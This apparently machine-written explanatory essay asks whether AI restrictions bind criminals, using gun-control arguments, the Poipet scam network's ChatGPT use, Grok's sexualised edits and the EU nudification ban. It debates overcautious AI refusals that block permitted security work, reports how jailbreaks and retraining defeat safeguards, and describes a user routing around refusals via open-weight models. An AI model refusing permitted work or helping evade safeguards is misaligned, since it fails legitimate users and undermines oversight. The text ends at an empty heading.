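# Whether AI restrictions bind criminals or only law-abiding users

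## AI rules, the people they address and the crimes they aim at

Restrictions on artificial intelligence are the laws, company policies and technical controls that limit who may build, offer or use AI systems, and for what purposes. A common objection is that criminals disobey rules anyway, so restrictions leave them as dangerous as before and burden only people who were never a threat. Opponents of gun laws have long made the same argument. Whether it holds for AI depends a good deal on the restriction, because AI rules differ in whom they address and how they could work.

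OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of scammers, probably based in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, who used ChatGPT in investment, romance and gambling scams. Some posed as police officers collecting fines. ChatGPT helped them invent personas, write and translate messages to their victims, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. After a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI closed the accounts, shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify how much money those people lost.

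Several rules could have hindered this network. Fraud is a crime almost everywhere, OpenAI's policies forbid it, and laws in Europe and the United States place duties on OpenAI itself. These rules apply to different people. A rule's addressee is the person or firm on whom it places a legal duty. Its target is the person whose harmful conduct lawmakers hope to reduce. In a law against fraud, the fraudster is both. In a law against selling alcohol to children, the shopkeeper is the addressee and the child who drinks is the target. Many AI rules resemble the alcohol law. If a legislature required OpenAI to screen its customers for fraud, the fraudsters' contempt for the law would have little effect on whether OpenAI complied.

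### Hosted models, open-weight models and safeguards

What a company can do about a fraudster depends on where the model runs. A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that turns a user's text into a reply. With a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, the file stays on the provider's computers. The user sends each request over the internet, so the provider can record, inspect or refuse it, or close the user's account.

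The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. Anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented, can download the file and run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer therefore has no account to close, cannot see the conversations, and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Safeguards are the measures that developers and providers take against misuse. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests. Providers add filters, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and employ investigators who look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The last step is to close the user's account. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with an open-weight model, and a user with some technical skill can weaken them by training the model further.

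A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel or split it into pieces that look harmless individually. Scammers often don't need jailbreaks. In OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), an earlier account of networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were simple tasks such as translation. A request to translate an affectionate message into Indonesian shows no sign of fraud, and a model that refused it would also turn away many honest couples. The evidence of a crime comes from a pattern, such as forty such messages to forty people from one account, or from an outside source, as with WhatsApp's tip.

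### AI rules by addressee

It helps to separate the developer, which trains a model, from the provider, which runs it for customers. OpenAI is both. (European law uses "provider" for both roles.)

The most elaborate rules fall on developers. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure, according to a table of the duties by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act* (2024). These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now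 inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads as the end of a cooperative grace period. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, and that civil society groups were complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

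Little of this may concern scammers. The definition of systemic risk reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers dangers that stem from a model's most powerful capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. A single romance scam falls far short of that. Large-scale fraud might qualify, but a regulator would have to argue that it does.

American rules for AI developers come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute think tank's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mostly require disclosure. California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California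 State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In December 2026 the state's attorney general and a state senator introduced a stricter bill that could change this, but it is still only a proposal (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

Provider duties concern the running service and include watching for misuse, closing accounts and checking who customers are. Company policy sets many of these duties. OpenAI presents the Poipet closures as enforcement of its own rules and cites no statute that obliged it to act. Some providers also use verified access, opening fuller capabilities only to users whose identity or purpose they have checked. Legislators have begun to address providers as well. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 California's governor had signed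 several bills on chatbots, while others that would bind chatbot providers and large platforms still awaited a decision.

A legislature can also ban a particular kind of tool. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Companies may not put image-making systems on the EU market unless the systems include adequate safeguards against such use (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

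Limits on releasing model weights are the category with the fewest rules. In one respect the AI Act is more lenient toward open release. According to Hogan Lovells' table, it exempts free open-source models from two of the documentation duties that other models carry. The table shows no such exception for the duties on systemic risk, so the developer of a very advanced open-weight model would still have to assess and reduce the dangers of publishing it. The Commission's power to restrict access could in principle apply too, but it would be most useful before publication because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

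Other rules address users. These include ordinary fraud law and providers' terms of service, which carry loss of the account as the penalty. Some legislators would also add punishment for crimes committed with AI. The EU's nudification ban partly addresses users too, because it forbids "the use" of such a system as well as its sale (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It is less certain how far this applies to private individuals, because the AI Act generally places no duties on people whose use is purely personal and non-professional.

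### Four kinds of offender

Criminals differ widely in skill, resources and commitment, so a rule that stops some of them may have no effect on others.

A novice wants to commit a particular crime but lacks the skill, which the model can provide. One novice might want to break into a company's network but be unable to write the software. Another might want to make a poison but have never worked in a laboratory.

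An opportunist acts without a settled plan, because the means are at hand, the act looks easy and detection seems unlikely. The standard case is a pupil who finds a nudification app and uses it on a photograph of a classmate. This takes little skill or commitment, and a modest obstacle might stop the pupil.

Professional criminals live off crime and would continue without AI. The Poipet network is one example. All the scam operations that OpenAI closed in the first nine months of 2025 used its models mainly to speed up familiar work, and one centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. Such groups have money, staff and alternatives. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men and combined typed ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot.

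A state-backed group works for a government or under its protection. It has salaries, time and specialists, and it need not fear prosecution at home. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that some of the accounts OpenAI closed early in 2026 had links to Chinese law enforcement. Attribution is often uncertain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces to Russia a set of accounts that promoted a sham research institute, but that origin does not prove that the Russian state gave the orders.

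These labels apply to a person in relation to one crime. A professional romance scammer who tries writing malicious software is a novice at it, and he may need a model far more for that than he ever did for scamming. The labels also fit organisations better than they fit everyone inside them. Some conversations from the Poipet accounts mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the people typing the messages were themselves victims of trafficking.

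### Three ways a rule can bind

Whether a restriction "binds" criminals is an ambiguous question, because the word has three meanings.

A rule binds people in duty when it places an obligation on them, whether or not they obey. It binds them in choice when it leads them to decide differently, usually because they fear the penalty or respect the law. It binds them in ability when it changes what they can do, by making the means unavailable or slower, more expensive or riskier to get. A speed limit, for example, binds every driver in duty, including those who ignore it. A visible patrol car binds in choice the drivers who slow down when they see it. An engine limiter binds a driver in ability even if he has never read the traffic code, because the manufacturer had the duty to fit it.

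Fraud law and OpenAI's terms imposed a duty on the scam networks from the start, with no visible effect. There is little evidence that the rules influenced the scammers' choices. Some operators at the Myanmar centre asked ChatGPT what penalties people face when the police catch them running online scams, so they had at least considered the threat, but the question doesn't show that they changed their plans. When workers are held in a compound by force, someone else decides whether they run scams.

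Account closures are meant to limit what people can do, and they worked on these groups without their cooperation, but it is unclear for how long. In its 2025 account, OpenAI says that scammers, especially the large centres, very often respond to a closure by trying to start again with some details of their behaviour changed. It doesn't say how many succeed. A closure may therefore delay a professional group by an afternoon or by several weeks, and the rule's value depends heavily on the length of the delay.

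Rules on developers and providers impose duties on companies, not on fraudsters. If they affect a fraudster, they do so by limiting what he is able to do or by adding enough trouble that he chooses to give up. Criminals will not obey such rules, but that does little to settle whether the rules affect them.

### Harm prevented and burden imposed

No rule stops every offender, and almost every rule burdens honest people to some degree, so the useful comparison is between the harm a restriction prevents and the burden it imposes.

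An estimate of the harm a safeguard prevents should exclude crimes that offenders go on to commit by other means. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard blocks 100 scams that would each have cost a victim $2,000, but 60 of the scammers switch to another model and carry on as before. The safeguard has prevented $80,000 in losses, rather than the $200,000 reached by counting every blocked scam. It may still be worthwhile if it costs little, while a rule that stopped 90 of the 100 scams could be a bad one if it also took a valuable tool away from millions of people.

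The burden includes the company's compliance costs, which customers partly pay, and the refusals, delays, identity checks and lost uses that people with lawful purposes face. Some lawful requests closely resemble criminal ones. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. The company has an interest in that figure, which is only an estimate, but the overlap is real. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a fraud sends the model much the same text as the person who wrote it, so a crude filter on scam messages would block both.

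## The argument that restrictions bind only people who obey the law

Opponents of AI restrictions often argue that the restrictions prevent almost no harm, which would make almost any burden on honest users too great. The most careful versions of this argument come from the American debate over guns.

### Huemer's compliance problem

In *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether it would be good for everyone to give up their guns, and whether it would be good to have a law telling them to. People don't always do what a law prescribes, a difficulty Huemer calls the compliance problem. He therefore proposes judging a law by whether things would improve if the people most inclined to obey it obeyed it and the people most inclined to break it broke it.

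A ban on private gun ownership does badly on this test. People who own guns for hunting or self-defence would be the most likely to hand them in, while those who own guns to rob or threaten others would be the most likely to keep them. Someone prepared to commit armed robbery has little reason to worry about a minor firearms offence. The ban would therefore mainly disarm the safer group. Huemer also points to the drug trade and to Prohibition, when people who wanted alcohol bought it from criminals. He adds that the United States has about 270 million guns for 247 million adults, and that a hundred-year-old gun may still work well.

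Supporters of gun control reply that ordinary people are dangerous too, because anyone might snap during a quarrel with a gun at hand. They cite figures showing that most murder victims knew their killers. Huemer answers that these killers are often the victim's drug dealer or a fellow gang member, and that most killers already have criminal records. His argument therefore depends on a factual claim about who does the harm, and that claim may not hold for every crime. It is more plausible for gang shootings than for sexual images that pupils make of their classmates.

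Huemer's conclusion is also narrower than the slogans it resembles. He argues only against a complete ban, which very few advocates of gun control propose, as DeBrabander points out in a review of Hugh LaFollette's *In Defense of Gun Control*. Advocates tend to favour measures such as waiting periods, safer storage and controls on private sales. Because Huemer holds that a ban would violate a right to self-defence, he requires it to prevent harms many times greater than those it caused. A ban could fail that standard and still disarm a fair number of criminals. Anyone who applies his conclusion to AI must either show that the AI restriction violates a comparable right or accept an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

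The test for gun bans also works well for AI restrictions, but the result depends on who has to obey the rule. A gun ban applies to gun owners, including criminals who own guns. If a rule applies to an AI company instead, a fraudster cannot defeat it by disobeying it, but he can look for another supplier.

### The futility syllogism

Daniel Polsby, a law professor, and James Wright, a sociologist, built their arguments on that possibility. Cook and Leitzel (1996) quote both in *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*. Polsby wrote in 1994 that lawful gun users face intense scrutiny while illicit markets "easily adapt" to whatever obstacles the state creates, and he offered a "futility theorem" to explain why gun controls either fail or do damage. Wright wrote in 1995 that felons rarely buy guns from shops, so rules on shop sales miss the vast majority of their purchases. He therefore predicted that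 a new national five-day waiting period would have no effect on criminals.

In Wright's version, criminals don't have to disobey the rule, because they buy elsewhere and never encounter it. This is the futility argument proper: controls on lawful channels cannot affect criminals, because criminals use other channels. Cook and Leitzel reduce it to a syllogism.

- Gun regulations apply only to the formal market, which consists of legal sales by licensed dealers.
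- Criminals get their guns informally, from friends, thieves or street sellers.
- Gun regulations therefore cannot affect how easily criminals get guns.

Cook and Leitzel's main objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because a rule can affect people to whom it doesn't apply. If every car factory closed, teenagers who had only ever bought used cars could no longer afford them. Lawful and illicit gun markets are linked in a similar way. Huemer nearly concedes the point when he says that drug users must buy from criminals "at high prices", since high prices may lead people to buy less, or later.

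They also reject the first premise as it stands, because the state can regulate the informal market directly. When they wrote, federal law already forbade private owners to transfer a gun to anyone they knew, or should have known, was a convicted felon. Such a rule may be hard to enforce, but it covers transfers outside gun shops.

These objections refute the claim that restrictions cannot affect criminals, but they don't show that any particular rule works, which Cook and Leitzel treat as a matter for evidence. Their first objection is also harder to apply to AI. A gun that one criminal holds is unavailable to the next, so a smaller supply raises the price for everyone, whereas ten thousand people can copy the same model file without using it up. Once a capable open-weight model is online, a rule on hosted models may not change its price at all. The second objection is easier to apply. A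 legislature could place duties on websites that distribute models with their refusals removed, or on companies that rent out the computers to run them, though some of those businesses would be abroad and some would ignore the law.

### The argument about AI

The software engineer Herman Õunapuu makes the argument bluntly in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security weaknesses in a product he was responsible for. It found one, which took a single line to fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. To apply for verified access, he would have had to wait several working days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from Anthropic's data retention, and Anthropic might still have refused. "You know who don't need to ask for approval? Criminals," he writes. He argues that they use open-weight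 models with the refusals removed, and reach their goals with or without the safe models.

Put more calmly, the argument has four premises.

1. The people who do the worst harm with AI already break the law.
2. One more prohibition will not deter them.
3. If one supplier turns them away, they can get the tools elsewhere.
4. The burden of the restriction falls on people who obey the law.

If all of this is true, the restriction imposes costs on honest users and prevents hardly any harm.

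Some supporters of regulation accept much of this argument. According to an article in Tech Policy Press that opposes exemptions for open models, open-source licences are meaningless against scammers, militaries and hostile states, who already operate outside the law and don't care about licence terms. Õunapuu agrees that such people ignore rules but draws the opposite conclusion. If the most dangerous users won't obey, a legislature can either give up on restrictions or place the duty on developers who will.

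Most of the dispute over rules for companies is therefore about whether criminals can get the tools elsewhere. The alternative has to be good enough for the crime, at a cost and delay the criminal will accept. A scammer who needs translations can probably find that today in a free model. A novice who needs a lot of expert help with a difficult crime may not, if the freely available models are worse at it or he can't set one up. A criminal doesn't always need another tool, either. According to an article on New York's AI legislation by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), training a model to behave well is more useful against accidents, such as bad advice, than against malicious users. If that is right, some criminals can keep using the restricted model and get round its refusals, and a rule that requires only such training would be less effective than hoped even if no other supplier existed.

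The premises can also be nearly true and still fail to support the conclusion. In an invented example, people already committed to crime cause $90 million of every $100 million lost to AI-enabled fraud, and opportunists cause the rest. A rule that prevents a tenth of the first group's harm and half of the second group's saves $14 million. Committed criminals still cause most of the harm, and nine-tenths of their share continues, but the rule is worth having if it costs honest users less than $14 million. The argument works only if the rule prevents hardly any harm or the burden on honest users is large.

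### When a restriction makes things worse

Õunapuu also tells Anthropic that it has made the world less safe. This is a claim of perversity, meaning that a rule increases crime, whereas a claim of futility means that the rule leaves crime unchanged. Both terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1991 book on conservative rhetoric, as does "jeopardy", the complaint that a reform damages some fundamental right or value. Opponents of a rule often claim futility and perversity together, as Polsby did, although a rule can't both leave crime unchanged and increase it.

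Cook and Leitzel work out what each claim requires by imagining a tax that adds $25 to the price of a new gun. The tax is futile if prices in the informal market barely rise, dangerous people hold as many guns as before, and the type of weapon seldom affects how deadly an attack is. It is perverse only if many potential victims also give up guns that were effective at deterring or repelling criminals. Huemer's view is close to the perversity claim. He cites surveys in which American criminals said they feared armed victims more than they feared the police, and infers that strict gun laws help criminals by disarming their victims.

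Cook and Leitzel point out that someone who thinks a gun makes a great difference to a person defending himself should presumably expect it to make a great difference to an attacker as well. This undercuts one claim that supports the futility argument, that a determined criminal would do as much damage with a knife.

The same problem arises with AI. A safeguard can make software less secure only if the restricted model is useful for finding flaws, and such a model would help attackers as well as defenders. The safeguard therefore does net harm only if attackers get round it more easily than defenders do. Õunapuu's experience doesn't establish that, because he got round it too. The safeguards delayed and frustrated him, but he turned to open-weight models running on European servers, among them the Chinese model GLM 5.3, which demonstrated the flaw in his product, helped to repair it and confirmed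 the repair.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, gives a reason to think that defenders do worse than attackers. Bianco argues that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, while most security teams depend on hosted models because they lack the money and skill to run comparable ones themselves. If a model refuses during a break-in, the analyst has to go back to working by hand while the intruder carries on. This is plausible in emergencies, when a defender has no time to find a substitute, but less so for routine work like Õunapuu's. Bianco writes for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the subject. Bianco also advises security teams to start monitoring how often models refuse them, which suggests that many don't yet know how much refusals hinder their work.

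Thomas Knapp, a libertarian commentator, makes both claims about limits on AI development in Garrison Center's *AI Regulation*, written after reports in May 2026 that the White House was considering security checks on new models before release. If every government restricts advanced AI, he argues, people who don't care about regulations will build it anyway, and those who are forbidden to use it will be more exposed to its dangers. He reasons that whatever can happen will happen. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish when it will happen. If a capability reaches criminals three years late, software companies have three years to fix the flaws it would have exposed, provided they can use something as good in the meantime.

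Many of the warnings that AI rules will backfire have little to do with crime. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, say that limiting open models to counter China would backfire by pushing other countries towards Chinese ones. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) similarly says that restrictions would get things "precisely backwards", because developers would build the open ecosystem on foreign tools. Both may be right about industrial competition, but their predictions don't show whether fraud or hacking would rise. A wider spread of foreign open-weight models would, however, give criminals more alternatives to restricted models.

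### "Then why have laws against murder?"

One rebuttal is that the argument would count against every law. Murderers break the law against murder, and nobody takes that as a reason to repeal it. Trevor Burrus, a gun-rights supporter at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this point against his own side in *Why the Gun Debate Never Ends* (2016), which the Foundation for Economic Education republished from *Forbes*. He says people break every law, so the useful question is whether a law's benefits exceed its costs.

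The rebuttal is fair against someone who argues only that criminals will break the rule. It does not answer a more careful opponent, who supports the laws against murder and fraud and wants the police to enforce them, but objects to an additional rule that restricts a tool before anyone has misused it. Many American critics of gun control hold this position. Cook and Leitzel report that these critics often propose severe punishment for people who misuse guns as the alternative to controls on everyone else. The equivalent for AI would be to punish people who use a model to commit fraud, without restricting the model itself.

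There are good reasons to treat the two sorts of law differently. The law against murder takes nothing of value from an honest person, whereas a limit on questions about software flaws takes something useful from people who repair software. Burrus himself notes that guns, unlike murder, have benefits. Even when the law against murder fails to deter, it lets the state arrest and imprison the murderer, while a preventive rule that a criminal sidesteps may achieve nothing. Bans on possession are a partial exception because they let the police act before anyone gets hurt, but they depend on somebody noticing the forbidden item. An officer who searches a car may well find a gun, but nobody is likely to come across an AI model on a private computer unless they are already investigating its owner.

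A better reply to the careful opponent explains why a state that already punishes harm would also want preventive rules. Cook and Leitzel compare these rules to driving laws. States punish drivers who cause crashes, but they also require drivers to hold a licence, stay sober and keep their vehicles safe. Police arrest drunk drivers who might have got home without hurting anyone, because waiting until they drove dangerously would often be too late.

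In their view, punishment alone would permit too much gun violence even if the police caught every offender. A killer cannot pay compensation equal to a life, and he may mind the prison term he gets instead less than everyone else minds the death. Teenagers, people with severe mental illness and people in a rage may not consider the consequences at all. In practice the police don't catch every offender, which strengthens the case for prevention.

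Much of this applies to AI. A scammer in a Cambodian compound has little to fear from a police force in Ohio, and a fourteen-year-old with a nudification app may never think about the penalty. But Cook and Leitzel argue that preventive rules improve matters only if they reduce dangerous people's access to the means of doing harm, and that the costs of compliance and enforcement must be weighed against the benefits. A rule on hosted models meets the access condition for the fourteen-year-old if he gives up when the first few apps block his requests, but not for the scammer if he has a good substitute running the same day.

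### Gun-rights writers who think criminals respond to incentives

Some opponents of gun control also criticize the claim that one more prohibition won't deter criminals. In the FEE article, Burrus calls it the mistake of "the over-motivated criminal", which assumes that every offender will stop at nothing to get a gun. He compares gun restrictions to a sandwich chain raising its prices by twenty cents. A customer who would have paid $30 for a sandwich doesn't notice, but a few others go elsewhere. Likewise, a background check may not deter a determined robber but may still deter someone who commits only easy, low-risk crimes.

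Burrus finds it odd that conservatives who say criminals ignore gun laws have also argued that longer prison sentences reduce crime. Longer sentences, like small obstacles, mostly influence offenders who were wavering. An opponent of gun control could reply that criminals respond to heavy penalties and ignore light ones. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can no longer claim that criminals are indifferent to law, and the dispute becomes how large and how likely a penalty has to be to deter them.

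Burrus is equally hard on supporters of gun control who think paperwork will stop anyone. Robbers used only their fists or feet, or the threat of them, in 44.5% of American robberies, and a firearm in 41.6%. Burrus infers that people willing to rob at such close quarters are not weakly motivated, so gun control might have little effect on robbery. That inference is shaky, because the figures show that many robbers manage without guns but are weak evidence about the robbers who do use one. Some of those, as he remarks elsewhere in the article, may lack the nerve to rob anyone without it. Evidence about AI can mislead in the same way, since romance scammers who worked for years before chatbots existed are a poor guide to people who would never have attempted a crime without one.

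## How much AI-enabled harm comes from people already breaking the law

The claim that the people who do the worst harm with AI already break the law can be trivially true, since anyone who commits fraud with a chatbot breaks the law by doing so. The futility argument depends on a stronger claim, that these people were offenders before they turned to AI and so already had the motive, the contacts and the habit of ignoring rules.

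"Worst" is ambiguous too, because it can mean the most harm per act or the most harm in total. In an invented example, a ransomware gang carries out five attacks, locking organisations' files and demanding payment, and each attack does $4 million of harm. Meanwhile, 50,000 people with no history of crime each do $1,000 of harm. Each of the gang's attacks does 4,000 times as much harm as one amateur's act, but the amateurs do $50 million of harm in total and the gang does $20 million. A rule that stopped half the amateurs but none of the gang's attacks would prevent $25 million of harm, which is more than shutting down the gang would prevent.

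### Who makes sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or having sex, are the best counterexample to the premise that AI-enabled harm comes from people already breaking the law. They once took some skill to make, but *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that ask only for an email address and an ordinary portrait, give away the first few images, and are easy enough for children to use. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) cites a UNICEF study of 11 countries, which found that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025. The number of people making the images could be smaller, since one pupil can make images of a whole class.

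Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 1.8% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection charity, 2% admitted to making such images. Most of them said they had downloaded the tool from an ordinary app store, but they numbered only about two dozen, so their answers are weak evidence about other makers. Neither figure shows how many of these people had committed other crimes, and some makers presumably lied.

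South Korean police caught 682 suspects in deepfake sex crimes in 2024, of whom 548 were teenagers and 104 were too young for criminal punishment. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, more than twenty girls reported fake nude pictures of themselves in 2023. A youth court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation for taking the girls' photographs from social media and sharing the fakes in WhatsApp groups.

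These figures probably overstate the share of pupils among all the people who make such images. A girl whose classmates circulate a picture can often name a suspect, but an adult who posts anonymously on a foreign website is much harder to find. It is also unsurprising that a 13-year-old has no convictions. Still, few of these children can have been the kind of offender the futility argument is about, a career criminal who could turn to an illicit supplier.

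Suppliers of nudification tools may be more likely than their customers to be already breaking the law. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. "Associated with" is a broad term. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 were named on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. Whoever builds such a page is running a business on abuse, but a visitor who follows the link may never have done anything like it before.

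### The Grok episode

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted a sexual deepfake previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the victim, make the image in private and publish it elsewhere. With the new feature, a user could reply to a woman's photograph on X with a request to undress her, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

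The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted images of men and children, classified 65% of a sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and scaled this up to about three million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the period as nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it analysed. These categories are broad, and a picture of someone in a bikini may be neither illegal nor unwelcome to the person it shows. Even if only a tenth of the three million were abusive, that would be 300,000 images in nine days.

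Nobody has published the criminal histories of the people who made these requests. It isn't clear how many people there were, because a small group could have made a large share of the images. Nudification sites were already easy to find in early December, so anyone determined to digitally undress a stranger could have done it then. Yet within days, according to the Times, Grok's output surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. This suggests that many users did it because a button under the photograph made it easy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some users may have moved over from the older sites and others wanted milder pictures than those sites sell.

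An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. X also restricted the feature from 8 January, limiting it to paying subscribers and blocking some kinds of edit in some countries.

Fontana and colleagues collected their data after that, from 19 February to 27 March. Of about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok made an image, roughly 3% produced sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. The drop from 65% to 3% can't be credited to the restrictions, because the two studies counted different things and the later one used a much narrower definition. The later figure still shows that the abuse continued. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals rather than public figures.

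### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The European Union's response applies mainly to companies. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so legislators were "going against the technology itself".

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has forbidden companies to offer an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also forbids them to offer a system without reasonable safeguards if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images out of it without significant technical modification. This second ban covers general-purpose products such as Grok and takes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account, so a company can't defend itself merely by pointing out that its terms of service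 forbid making such images.

The ban also covers anyone who uses a system to make such images. The AI Act exempts purely personal use, which would seem to cover the pupil with an app, but the European Commission said in guidelines issued in 2025, before this ban existed, that criminal activities should not count as purely personal. A private user may therefore be bound if making the image is already a crime where he lives, in which case the ban would add a second prohibition to one he was already breaking.

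Enforcement has started slowly. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, according to Köver. Austria had not named a responsible authority by the day the ban took effect, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026).

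*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a realistic picture of a nonexistent woman, none of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test can't prove that any site broke the ban, because the picture showed no real person, but it gives little sign of working safeguards. The only site that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

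One day is too short to judge a law, but the result does show that the people a rule applies to can be lawbreakers too, and that the futility argument may apply to them. Operators who hide abroad may ignore EU law as readily as fraudsters ignore fraud law. But their sites depend on larger companies. Mantzarlis found them using services from Google and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, and found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of them. The European Commission has started with such companies, announcing in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop these tools from spreading.

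Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American law on such images did not suppress activity on three forums where people make them. But forum members are probably among the most committed users, so their persistence is weak evidence of whether a pupil would go looking for a tool that is no longer in the app store.

### Fraud, ransomware and state-backed hacking

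The premise fits other crimes much better. Large-scale fraud like the Poipet network's needs bank accounts to receive the money and people to move it on. Ransomware usually takes a similar division of labour, with people to break in, negotiate and launder the payment. A person who can arrange all this has generally broken the law before.

State-backed groups are a slightly odd fit for the premise. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. The hackers were breaking the laws of their victims' countries, but perhaps not any law that their own government wanted to enforce. They may have no criminal records, but their training and protection from prosecution matter more to the futility argument than whether they have been convicted.

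Organised groups may well cause most of the harm, measured in money lost, but investigators' reports probably exaggerate their share. AI companies look for patterns across many accounts, so they are more likely to notice a scam compound running hundreds of conversations than someone who cheats one acquaintance and stops. Some of the people organised groups recruit may also be first-time offenders, such as someone who answers an advertisement and lends a gang his bank account.

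### First offenders in court and police records

A few cases show what AI can add for a newcomer, and how hard that contribution is to measure. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a 25-year-old man who had pieced together ransomware from the answers of several AI services. He had no background in IT and hoped to make money from ransoms. The court gave him a suspended prison sentence, and nobody is known to have been attacked with the program. He was new to writing malicious software, but police were already investigating him for a separate fraud involving a false identity when they found the program.

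The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 is a clearer example. He was a serving soldier in the American special forces, and police said he had no criminal record and had not been known to them or the FBI. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to set them off with a gunshot. OpenAI said the model had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people, so no court tested how much the answers had helped. Given his military background, he might have managed without them.

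People who study catastrophic risks worry about this kind of attacker, but with a far more destructive weapon. Such attackers are very rare but still matter, because a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to an average of ten deaths a year. Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction. A supporter of a rule still has to show that AI makes the attack more likely and that the rule reduces that risk.

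### People who have not yet offended

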